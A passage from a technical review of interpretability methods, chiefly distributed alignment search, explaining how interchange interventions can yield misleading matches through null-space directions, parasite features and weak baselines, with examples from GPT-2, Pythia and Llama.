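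A divergent state can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the altered state yields A until a context value passes 0.75, then yields a third class. No natural state yields the third class until the value passes 1.25. Nobody can test every context, so the researchers recommend reporting any divergence that affects the later layers and repeating interventions in varied contexts.

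Their proposed remedy is an extra training loss, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, one collects natural states in which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap is meant to produce, and averages them into a target, h_CL. The loss penalises distance from the target and rewards pointing in the same direction:

L_CL = ½ ‖h\* − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h\*, h_CL).

Training then minimises the usual DAS error plus ε times L_CL. With small ε, the IIA of Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model stayed the same while the EMD fell. Few inputs in the original dataset supplied suitable natural states, so the researchers had to generate more.

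A second version applies the loss only to the coordinates assigned to variables, and can replace the DAS error. Grant and colleagues tried it on a small classifier with ten classes and artificial hidden states. The EMD along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 percent either way. But when they learned a map on one group of classes and tested it on another, the new loss gave higher IIA. Across 30 training runs, the EMD in training accounted for 73 percent of the variance in IIA on the other group. The runs didn't all use the same loss, though, so the correlation doesn't show that divergence caused the lower IIA.

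The researchers acknowledge that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target can also be off-distribution, because an average of natural states needn't resemble any of them. In their circuit, for example, the average of the A states isn't classified as A.

A strict ban on off-distribution states would block the construction in the proof, which sends mixed vectors to states that neither inputs nor earlier interventions produce. But any tolerance would allow the construction again, because if some input gives the wanted answer without a tie, every state close enough to that input's hidden state gives it too. The proof could therefore place each mixed vector within a millionth of a natural state, and a measure such as EMD would detect almost nothing.

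Even a strict ban would allow some uninformative matches, such as the one from the four-step map for the two-bit network. It would also exclude the single swaps in the OR network, where the divergence is harmless.

### What counts as an intervention on a variable

An experimenter who overwrites some coordinates and calls this "an intervention on V" assumes that the operation changes only V. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how such an assumption can make a causal model impossible to refute.

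In their example, Sofia believes that A causes B. Her model predicts that setting B to 5 won't change the distribution of A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He then sets B to 5 another way. This time A keeps its distribution, and Sofia declares her model confirmed. But she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if A's distribution doesn't change, so her prediction would come true even if B caused A. The rival model, in which B causes A, predicts that A will average 2.5 once B is set to 5. Sofia would dismiss that result too, because the distribution of A would have changed.

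Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this circular reading of "intervention", every model that fits the ordinary data also gives valid predictions about interventions. They also list several desirable properties of a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions, and prove that any rule with all of them is circular. Experiments can still refute causal models, but only given assumptions about what counts as an intervention. Protocols and background knowledge often supply these assumptions implicitly.

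The training stage of DAS resembles Sofia's reasoning. Gradient descent adjusts the map until overwriting the chosen coordinates has the effects that changing V would have in the algorithm, and the experimenter then calls the overwriting an intervention on V. If any map is allowed, the experimenter can always explain a failed swap by saying that the search hasn't yet found the right operation, and Theorem 1 guarantees that one exists. This reasoning is circular unless something other than the result decides which operation counts. The experimenter can freeze the map and then predict the results of new interventions, or fix in advance which parts of the network may stand for a variable.

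Requiring hard interventions, which set variables to constants, excludes nothing unless one first specifies which coordinates are basic. Every interchange intervention sets some of its own map's coordinates to constants, even though the same operation may depend on the network's current state when described in terms of the original units.

### Blocks of variables fixed in advance

Some learning methods divide a representation into blocks without reference to any algorithm an experimenter might later test. Under suitable assumptions, these methods are block-identifiable, meaning that separate training runs recover the same blocks, though possibly in a different order and with different coordinates inside each. Zaghw and colleagues ask whether a causal abstraction built on such blocks still holds when the order and coordinates change.

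They prove that any invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, preserves every constructive abstraction in which each block stands for one variable, as long as one keeps track of where the blocks went. They also prove that any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

A change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose four bits form the blocks (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), and the algorithm's variables are x1 XOR x2 and x3 XOR x4. Adding x3 to both x1 and x2, modulo 2, mixes the blocks but leaves both variables unchanged, because the two additions cancel in x1 XOR x2.

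The whole block is therefore the unit to intervene on and report. A single coordinate within it may mean nothing in another training run. The theorem also implies that if the experimenter fixes the blocks before searching and allows only maps that act within them, swapping a whole block copies the same activations whatever the map. The experimenter then chooses only which block stands for which variable, so ten blocks and two variables give 90 options instead of a continuum. This restriction rules out the construction in the proof, which needs each coordinate to depend on the entire hidden state.

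Zaghw and colleagues tested how well interventions transfer between models. They trained eleven autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs) on synthetic data and kept one as a reference. Only four of the other ten reconstructed the data accurately enough to use. The researchers edited a block in the reference model to change one known factor, translated the edit into the other models, and compared the results with what the true generating process would have produced. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

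The test was favourable because the autoencoders' structure matched the process that generated the data and the researchers had labels for the factors. The theorem assumes that the blocks and an exact abstraction are given, and finding suitable blocks in a real network remains an open problem.

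## How a restricted mapping can still succeed for the wrong reason

A linear alignment map can't use the construction behind Theorem 1, but it can still succeed by a simpler accident. To pass the test, an intervention must pick up a difference between the source and the base and change the output in the right direction. Because IIA measures only the resulting output, an intervention can pass even if the network never uses that difference to produce that output, since the map itself can link the two.

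### An idle direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave the first detailed account of this problem. They illustrate it with a network that takes a number x, stores the hidden state h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃,

which equals x. Nothing downstream depends on h₁, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant, because it is 0 on every input but would change the output if someone set it to another value. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

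Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Copying h₃ from the source gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. We can instead swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The source and base states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The new state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the source's output even though h₃ still has its base value of 1. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected unit, h₁, and it changed the output through the dormant unit, h₂.

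This is an ordinary swap along one direction, so a rotation is enough to produce it. To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into two perpendicular parts. One part lies in the null space of the next weight matrix, so the matrix sends it to zero. The other lies in the row space, so it affects the matrix's output. They then repeat the swap along the row-space part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original intervention depended on activity that the matrix sends to zero.

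### The experiment on GPT-2 Small

They looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the indirect object identification task. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the order of the two names, such as "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model solves this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. It travels through the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

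Layer 8 also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task. It multiplies its 3,072 activations by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on new names, objects and sentence templates. Their main score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A score above 100 percent means the average preference has reversed.

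| What the swap copies | Reduction in preference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Null-space part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
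| Null-space part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The direction in the MLP removes almost half of the preference, but most of that effect disappears without the null-space part. Copying the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in both checks. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the three main name-copying heads' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so for these rows "null space" means the directions that don't affect those three heads.

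In a more convincing control, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction in its activations, with an even larger effect on the output. Random weights have not learned to represent name order, so finding such a direction in the trained MLP is little evidence of what the MLP learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that uses it, even if the MLP does nothing for the task. The MLP's output matrix can usually produce any vector in the residual stream, including the one that the later component responds to, so a dormant direction exists. The MLP also receives the feature in its input, and its activations tend to keep the two classes apart, even within the matrix's null space.

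Makelov and colleagues found the effect in factual recall too. In the larger GPT-2 XL, swaps along single directions in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part of the direction, and copying the whole activation did almost nothing. This helps explain an earlier finding about ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that ROME edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that, in a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, which also fails without its null-space part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model stores the fact.

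### Does using the null space make a match unfaithful?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these cases illusions. Geiger also co-wrote the peer-reviewed version of the paper it replies to, which has the same title as the original (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

They mainly argue that a faithful direction may also lie partly in a null space, the set of directions that the next layer ignores. Inputs make a layer's activations vary in many directions, and that variation can include null-space directions. A direction that captures how the network represents a variable will therefore often have a null-space part.

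In their example, the small network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), and everyone agrees that h₃ is the one unit that carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), but the row-space part of that direction is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects h₃.

This figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its own length, about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the shortfall, but it removes the shortfall by making the output exactly 5. The test still can't single out the spurious direction in this network, with or without rescaling. The direction that joins h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 with rescaling, and without it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h₃ is. The test fails here because the network has only one output, so the row-space parts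 of all directions differ only in length. In GPT-2 Small, the row space has 768 dimensions, and the test can give different answers for different directions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that rotating the first two coordinates of the small network turns its computation into x − x + x. In these coordinates, the spurious direction is an ordinary unit that carries x to the output, and another unit cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but consider such cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain a cancelling pair, as would MLPs with random weights. They admit they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation that would settle the question.

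The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP result was a success. GPT-2 Small solves the task over 90 percent of the time, so Wu and colleagues see an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. The log-odds score can also exaggerate a small effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right answer from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, it removes half the model's preference for that answer without changing what the model does. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that supplies half of it matters even if it flips few answers alone.

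Wu and colleagues' own experiments give this reply some support. They reproduced the contrast, with an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. They also found that each attention head in layer 8 scored 0 percent by itself, although the combined output of the heads reached about 48 percent. A component with a low IIA may therefore still contribute.

Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Success shows only that a swap can transfer the source's answer, which matches an algorithm that always returns the source's answer. Because DAS has learned parameters, it needs many training examples and separate test examples.

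The reply refutes the idea that a null-space part is enough to discredit a match. The whole-activation swap and the random-weights control don't depend on that idea, and both still count against the MLP direction. But nobody who judged by IIA would have reported an algorithm based on an IIA of 4.2 percent. A spurious match would be a more serious problem if it had a high IIA on held-out inputs and the algorithm was one a researcher might plausibly propose.

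### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, whose authors include Denis Sutter, describes such a case. It treats a feature as having an input side, a rule f that computes the feature's value (0 or 1) from the input, and an output side, a rule g for what the network should do given that value. A parasite feature joins an input side and an output side that the network doesn't connect.

We can add one neuron to a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a direction at 45 degrees between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number varies with gender and also affects the verb. Swapping activations along this direction between inputs can make gender appear to decide whether the next word is "is" or "are".

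Real models can fail this way without an extra neuron, because they already represent the subject's gender, which they need for pronouns, and have directions that control verb number. The gender direction, which separates the inputs, can be used elsewhere in the model, and the verb-number direction, which steers the output, may be active on other inputs. Makelov and colleagues' illusions are the special case in which the first direction is disconnected and the second is dormant. In the broader case, the altered hidden state may resemble one that the model reaches on its own from different inputs, so a check for off-distribution states may detect little.

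### Gender and verb number in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first encodes the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The second determines the verb's number, so the verb is singular when this coordinate is negative and plural when it is positive. All subjects in the experiment are singular, and the second coordinate is always −2. "The man" gives (−1, −2) and "the woman" gives (1, −2).

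Under the false algorithm, masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, a successful swap must raise the second coordinate from −2 to above 0.

A one-coordinate rotation reads and writes along the same unit vector, (cos θ, sin θ). The two states differ by (2, 0), so the swap adds

2 cos θ (cos θ, sin θ).

The second coordinate rises by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, which can't exceed 1. Even at the best angle, 45 degrees, the coordinate only reaches −1, so the verb stays singular.

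An invertible linear map can instead read along (1, 0) and write along (1, 1.5), since their dot product is 1. The swap then adds 2 × (1, 1.5) = (2, 3).

| | State | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | (−1, −2) | is |
| Source, "the woman" | (1, −2) | is |
| Base after a swap through the 45-degree rotation | (0, −1) | is |
| Base after a swap through the linear map | (1, 1) | are |
| Base after copying both coordinates | (1, −2) | is |

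With the roles reversed, the linear map sends "the woman" to (−1, −5), which gives "is", as the false algorithm predicts. But copying both coordinates changes nothing, because a singular subject of either gender takes a singular verb. In GPT-2's MLP, swapping one direction likewise had an effect that swapping the whole activation did not.

The rotation's failure depends on the scale of the numbers. If the model encoded gender as −3 and +3, the same 45-degree rotation would shift the second coordinate by 3 and flip the verb.

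### When such a map exists

*Parasite Features* generalises the example to hidden states of any size. Let c be a unit vector that separates the inputs and s a unit vector that steers the output. The paper's theorem for invertible linear maps has three conditions:

1. Steerability. The network's output follows g for the value 1 whenever h · s is above some threshold δ_steer, and g for the value 0 whenever h · s is below −δ_steer.
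2. Discrimination. h · c is above some threshold δ_disc for every input with f = 1, and below −δ_disc for every input with f = 0.
3. Sufficient separation. The vectors c and s are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

Here "max" is the largest value of |h · s| on any input, "gap" is the smallest distance between |h · s| and the steering threshold, and "spread" is the largest difference in h · c between two inputs of the same class. The hidden states are centred on zero along both s and c.

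The proof builds a map that reads along c and writes along

u = (1 − λρ) c + λs, where ρ = c · s.

The dot product c · u is 1 for any λ, so an invertible map with these two vectors exists. For each unit of difference along c, a swap moves the state along s by

k = u · s = ρ + λ(1 − ρ²).

One can give k any value by choosing λ, and k has to meet only two requirements. When the base and source belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2δ_disc along c, and the resulting shift must be large enough to carry any state past the steering threshold. It is if 2δ_disc k > max + δ_steer. When they belong to the same class, the shift must not cross a threshold, and it doesn't if spread × k < gap. The third condition holds exactly when some k meets both requirements. In the gender example, ρ = 0, k = 1.5, and states of the same gender are identical, so the second requirement is met automatically.

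Nothing in the three conditions concerns whether the network uses c to set s. The two vectors can be perpendicular and represent unrelated concepts.

The proof also assumes, though the conditions don't state it, that the network already gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. If the base and source are both "the woman", the swap does nothing and the verb stays singular, but the false algorithm predicts a plural. So the theorem doesn't strictly cover the gender example. It does cover false accounts of tasks that the network solves, which are the ones a researcher might believe.

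For rotations, an appendix proves a similar theorem with stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify a difference, and the proof has to read and write along the vector halfway between c and s. (The printed version uses c − s, which pushes the state in the wrong direction, but c + s gives the stated result.) After a swap, the state's position along s is

½ (s_base + s_source) + ½ (c_source − c_base),

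where the subscripts give the two states' positions along s and c. To flip every answer, the classes must lie far apart along c compared with how far any state lies from zero along s:

δ_disc > max + δ_steer.

Swaps within a class leave the output unchanged only if the spread along c plus the spread along s is less than twice the gap. The example fails the first requirement when gender is at ±1, since 1 is less than 2, but meets it when gender is at ±3.

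### Gender and the carry in real models

One test used a family of maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map first rotates the hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the others alone. The experimenter swaps only one of those two coordinates. This lets the reading and writing vectors differ within a single plane, which can be drawn.

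The first case study tested the gender example on Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model that handles both pronouns and verbs well. It trained maps at the subject's last token on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. Since many continuations are grammatical, it measured the change in log-odds between plural and singular verbs instead of IIA. Swaps within one gender were supposed to leave the odds unchanged. The larger family of maps made subject gender strongly control verb number, with the greatest effect in layer 4. Rotations had a noticeable but weaker effect.

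No linguist would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so this parasite does little harm. The second case study concerns an algorithm that researchers had taken seriously. Aaron Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) includes a hypothesis about how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. According to this hypothesis, the model adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and records in a carry variable whether the ones digits sum to more than 9. For example, the base might be 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source 18 + 11, which doesn't. Under this algorithm, replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the answer from 91 to 81.

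Llama solves over 99 percent of these problems, but rotations had failed to find the carry variable. The larger family of maps found it. After training on 34,400 pairs, a map in layer 20 produced the predicted sum at least 96.6 percent of the time on 1,000 held-out pairs. This is an excellent match by the usual standard, and it was achieved with a natural hypothesis and a linear map.

The researchers then kept the carry as the input side but trained the map to change the answer by a number n from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With n = 7, the swap above should turn 91 into 84. No method of addition works this way, yet the same family of maps reached at least 96.6 percent for every n. Nine false algorithms therefore matched about as well as the plausible one, so the plausible one's match is almost no evidence that the network uses it.

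A sentiment task gave a similar result. The researchers gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", each followed by a prompt to state the overall sentiment. The sentiment depends on the adjectives, but they trained a map in which the type of noun determined it, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between the two types increased the probability of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of 37 on average.

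### Telling a parasite from a real variable

The main diagnostic in *Parasite Features* is a map of outputs over the learned plane. For each point in the plane, *Parasite Features* takes a random test prompt, moves its hidden state to that point without changing its coordinates outside the plane, and records how the output changes.

If the model uses a variable, each class of prompts should lie in the region that produces that class's output. This was true for ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1b, where singular subjects lay in the region for singular verbs and plural subjects in the region for plural verbs. The parasites didn't fit this pattern. Prompts with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a zone where the answer didn't change. The regions that added or subtracted 10 lay on either side of this zone, along the other diagonal, and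 a swap could reach them only by moving the state to a part of the plane that contained no prompts.

This suggests an easier check that needs no drawing. If both groups lie in the neutral zone, copying both coordinates from the source should leave the answer unchanged, even though copying one of them changes it. For a real variable, copying both coordinates should work about as well as copying the single one. This check isn't conclusive, since a second variable in the same plane could cancel the first, as in the x − x + x description of the small network.

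The angle between the two directions is another proposed sign of a parasite. In both parasites, the direction that separates the prompts is perpendicular to the one that steers the output, whereas in the faithful case the two can line up. The angle is weak evidence by itself, because an invertible linear map can make any two different directions perpendicular. The theorem also allows parasites whose directions aren't perpendicular. The drawing is more informative because it shows whether moving from one class of prompts to the other crosses a boundary between outputs, which no change of coordinates can alter.

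Ablation tests whether the model needs the plane. When the researchers removed the plane for the carry variable from the hidden state in layer 20, accuracy fell from 99.1 percent to 98.8 percent. Removing random planes gave 99.12 percent, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The learned plane may therefore matter slightly more than a random one, but losing the carry would lower accuracy far more. If all ones digits are equally common, 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry, so a model that never carried would get about 45 percent of its sums wrong.

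The researchers acknowledge a known weakness of ablation, which is that later components of a language model sometimes make up for the loss of an earlier one. The model might also hold a second copy of the carry, or have finished using it before layer 20. High accuracy after ablation therefore shows that the plane isn't necessary at that point, which is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use it. This test can't be applied to the task with gender and verbs, because the model doesn't perform that task correctly even before ablation.

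By definition, a parasite joins two directions that are "causally independent" in the model. Deciding what counts as causally independent is the hardest part of the diagnosis, and the paper uses the term informally. It offers two conditions that should usually be enough. The first is that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and verb number. The second is that moving along the first direction doesn't affect the output boundary set by the second. Neither condition is strictly necessary, because a model can process related features separately or offset an interaction between two directions in normal use.

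The first condition is enough to decide the case of gender and verbs, because anyone who knows English can see that the algorithm is wrong. A carry and an increase of 10 are obviously related, so deciding that case takes the map of outputs, the ablation and the nine absurd variants together. The variants are the easiest of these to use elsewhere. An experimenter can keep the way the variable is computed from the input, replace its effects on the output with ones no sensible algorithm would have, and check whether the search succeeds just as well.

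Finding a parasite also does not prove that the hypothesised variable is absent. Llama may still compute a carry and store it in another layer or in a non-linear form. The match no longer counts as evidence for the hypothesis, which is about as plausible as it was before the search.

### What follows for ordinary DAS

Standard DAS uses rotations, and the carry example is not evidence that rotations produce false matches with high IIA. Rotations found no match there, which is the right result if the model does not represent the carry linearly. DAS also used rotations in its earlier successes on the equality network and on arithmetic with months, and nobody has shown that those matches were false.

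The theorem for rotations shows that such matches are possible. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not measure how often trained models meet them. One condition is that the classes lie far apart compared with the steering distance. This is hard to meet for a single coordinate but may be easier for features that a model represents strongly.

The experiments with other models leave some doubt. On the task with gender and verbs, the larger family beat rotations in Qwen2-1.5b, with a best log-odds change of 2.83 against 2.03. In GPT2-medium, rotations did as well as the larger family, with 2.53 against 2.46. A change of 2.53 multiplies the odds of the plural verb over the singular by about 13. That is a sizeable effect from an algorithm that is certainly wrong, though it isn't a false match by the standard of IIA, because the plural need not become more likely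 than the singular. The researchers suggest that rotations may be finding parasites in this model, but leave the question open.

Where the experimenter searches also matters. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, through which all information at a token position must pass to reach later layers. In GPT-2 Small, the attention heads bypassed the MLP, but no earlier component can bypass a swap in the residual stream. The maps for Pythia and Llama also acted on the residual stream, however, so searching there protects against a hidden bypass but not against parasites in general.

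## Tests on new inputs and against chance

DAS fits its map to a finite set of training pairs, each made of a base input and a source input. Even if the family of maps is simple and the site is well chosen, the map may fit only those pairs and reveal nothing more general about the network. The experimenter can check this by freezing the map and testing it on new inputs, and by running the same search where there is nothing to find.

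### Four kinds of new input

The easiest test uses held-out pairs, which combine familiar material in new ways. If a dataset has 100 names and every prompt mentions two of them, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. Every sentence in the test set can be new even though each name appeared many times in the map's training data, so a map can pass by learning something separate about each name.

Some searches fail on new inputs. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in Olmo-3-7B, a language model with public checkpoints from several stages of training. In each pair of sums, the carry into one column differed, and swapping it should have changed only that column's digit. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap gave the predicted answer once (1.6 percent) at an early checkpoint and eight times (12.5 percent)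 in the final model. Linear probes could read the carry from the hidden states at both checkpoints. Dalton also copied whole activations, choosing the layer and the number of tokens on a separate development set, but this never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs.

A harder test uses values held out of training, such as new names or words. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a study of number agreement, fitted DAS on real words before adding any novel words to the model. It then tested the novel words at the layer with the best average score, which is fair if that average comes from the real words alone. But parasites can pass this kind of test. The map that made the type of noun determine a sentence's sentiment also worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data.

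New sentence templates express the same variable differently. For example, Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new templates as well as new names and objects. A new template may also move the variable to another token, so a failure can mean that the experimenter intervened at the wrong position.

Tests on new tasks are the most demanding, because later layers must use the variable in a computation that was not part of the search. Feucht and colleagues copied the state from "6+8=" into a question about months and got February, which fitting alone could not easily explain. A failure would have been easier to explain, since a network may keep a separate version of a variable for each task. As test inputs differ more from the training pairs, success becomes stronger evidence for the claim and failure becomes weaker evidence against it.

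### The test with unseen names

In their main experiment on indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues kept every test sentence out of training, but the same names occurred in both sets. In an appendix, they repeated the search on the 410M Pythia model, intervening at layer 12, with no names shared between the training and test sets.

| Model and map | Shared names | No names in common |
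|---|---|---|
| Untrained, RevNet | perfect | no alignment found |
| Trained, RevNet | perfect | perfect |
| Trained, linear | nearly perfect | "reasonably high" |

In the appendix, Sutter and colleagues show the scores in a bar chart and describe them only in these terms. In the main text, they report that the map fails to generalise to new names but do not mention that this happened only in the untrained model.

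A plausible reason is that an untrained model gives each name an arbitrary vector. A flexible map can learn what to do with each vector it is trained on, but this doesn't help with the vectors of new names. A trained model has to handle all names in much the same way to solve the task, so what the map learns from some names carries over to others.

Testing on unseen names restores some evidential weight to flexible maps. A RevNet succeeded on both the trained and untrained models when the training and test inputs shared names, but its success distinguished the two models when the test names were new. This result comes from a single task, layer and model size, and a failed search doesn't prove that no map would generalise.

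The test also doesn't show which algorithm the trained model runs, because nobody tried a rival algorithm on unseen names. The experiments on small networks suggest that a rival might pass. Their inputs were random vectors, so almost every object in the test interventions was new, yet RevNets scored highly on a wrong algorithm and on untrained networks. A new random vector from the same small region may be close enough to the training vectors for a map to interpolate, whereas a new name in an untrained model is unrelated to the old ones. Whether a value is new enough therefore depends on how the network represents it.

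### What a match on some inputs implies about others

Without further assumptions, a perfect match on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee a match on the next input. Suppose a network copies its two inputs, x1 and x2, to hidden units h1 and h2, and then copies h1 to its output. In the experiment, x1 and x2 are always equal. Someone proposes an algorithm that copies its single input to a variable V and then copies V to the output. They read the algorithm's input from x2 and V from h1. The algorithm matches the network on every input tested, but when x1 and x2 differ, the algorithm outputs x2 and the network outputs x1.

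| Case | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0, 0), V set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1), V set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows cover every case the experiment allows, and all of them match. But the algorithm makes x2 the cause of the output, when the cause is x1. Interventions on V can't reveal this mistake because they leave both inputs unchanged, so the test has to include an input with x1 ≠ x2.

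Any claim about how a network behaves on new inputs needs assumptions, because no experiment can exclude every network that matches an algorithm on the tested inputs and fails on others. Suppose a network matches an algorithm on n inputs, and each input carries a different number from 1 to n that the network ignores. Now change the network so that it adds 1 to its output whenever the number is above n. The changed network still matches the algorithm on all n inputs but fails on input n + 1. One might object that requiring evidence about new inputs therefore sets too high a standard for any causal model, but researchers still have to say which assumptions make their methods reasonable.

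Another option is to add the condition "x1 = x2" to the claim, which makes its predictions correct. Such narrow claims are often useful, since trained networks may rely on mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on adversarial ones. But the explanation is still wrong even where the condition holds. On the input (1, 1), the output is 1 because x1 is 1, and x2 doesn't affect it.

Networks that change their behaviour after the nth input are contrived, but correlated inputs are common. If the two nouns in every training sentence have the same number, as in "The author near the senator is", a map that fits the data may have found the number of the subject or the number of the nearest noun. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, avoids this by pairing "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators". The nearest noun is the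 same in both, so only the subject can account for the change of verb. An experimenter can look for such correlations in the training pairs and use test pairs that lack them.

### Untrained networks and other null hypotheses

A score on new inputs also needs a baseline. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions with a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, since many of its methods find plausible explanations in random networks. It recommends running the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the proposed mechanism and using their scores as a null distribution.

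If B such networks give scores T₁ to T_B and the real network gives T_obs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

Suppose DAS reaches 95 percent IIA on a trained network and less than that on each of 20 untrained ones. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of the untrained networks also reach 95 percent, p rises to 3/21, or 0.14. Each null score requires a full new DAS search, with as much tuning as the original.

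The choice of null determines what the comparison can exclude.

| Null | What it leaves intact | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture | Whether training matters at all |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Information in the token embeddings | Whether the trained layers add anything |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned earlier | Whether the match appears when the skill does |
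| Randomly rotated hidden state | Information in the layer | Whether individual units matter |
| Shuffled labels | Network and inputs | Whether the score comes from memorising |
| Arbitrary outputs | Network and inputs | Whether the search can impose any behaviour |

Some of these nulls are uninformative for some methods. For example, rotating a hidden state doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, so it can't serve as a null for that method. Shuffled labels are mainly useful for judging a training score, since no map can predict them on held-out pairs.

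*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the test with probes. In the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Another experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, and they still explained about 38 percent after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by a wide margin at the end of the network.

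The trained models may still contain the information despite these results. Much of it is already in the input, and random layers preserve it, so a high score on an untrained network is expected if the claim is only that a hidden state contains some variable. The same score weakens the case that the network learned to compute the variable, because only the improvement over the untrained network supports that claim.

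A high IIA on an untrained network undermines a claim of implementation, because the map must be supplying steps that the network lacks and could do the same in a trained network. It doesn't affect a claim about control, since interventions through the map do steer the untrained network.

A low score on untrained networks is only partly reassuring, because a false claim is usually about a network that has learned something other than what is claimed. An untrained Llama can't add, so a search for the carry would presumably fail there, but searches for nine absurd variants of the carry algorithm succeeded in the trained model.

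### Control tasks

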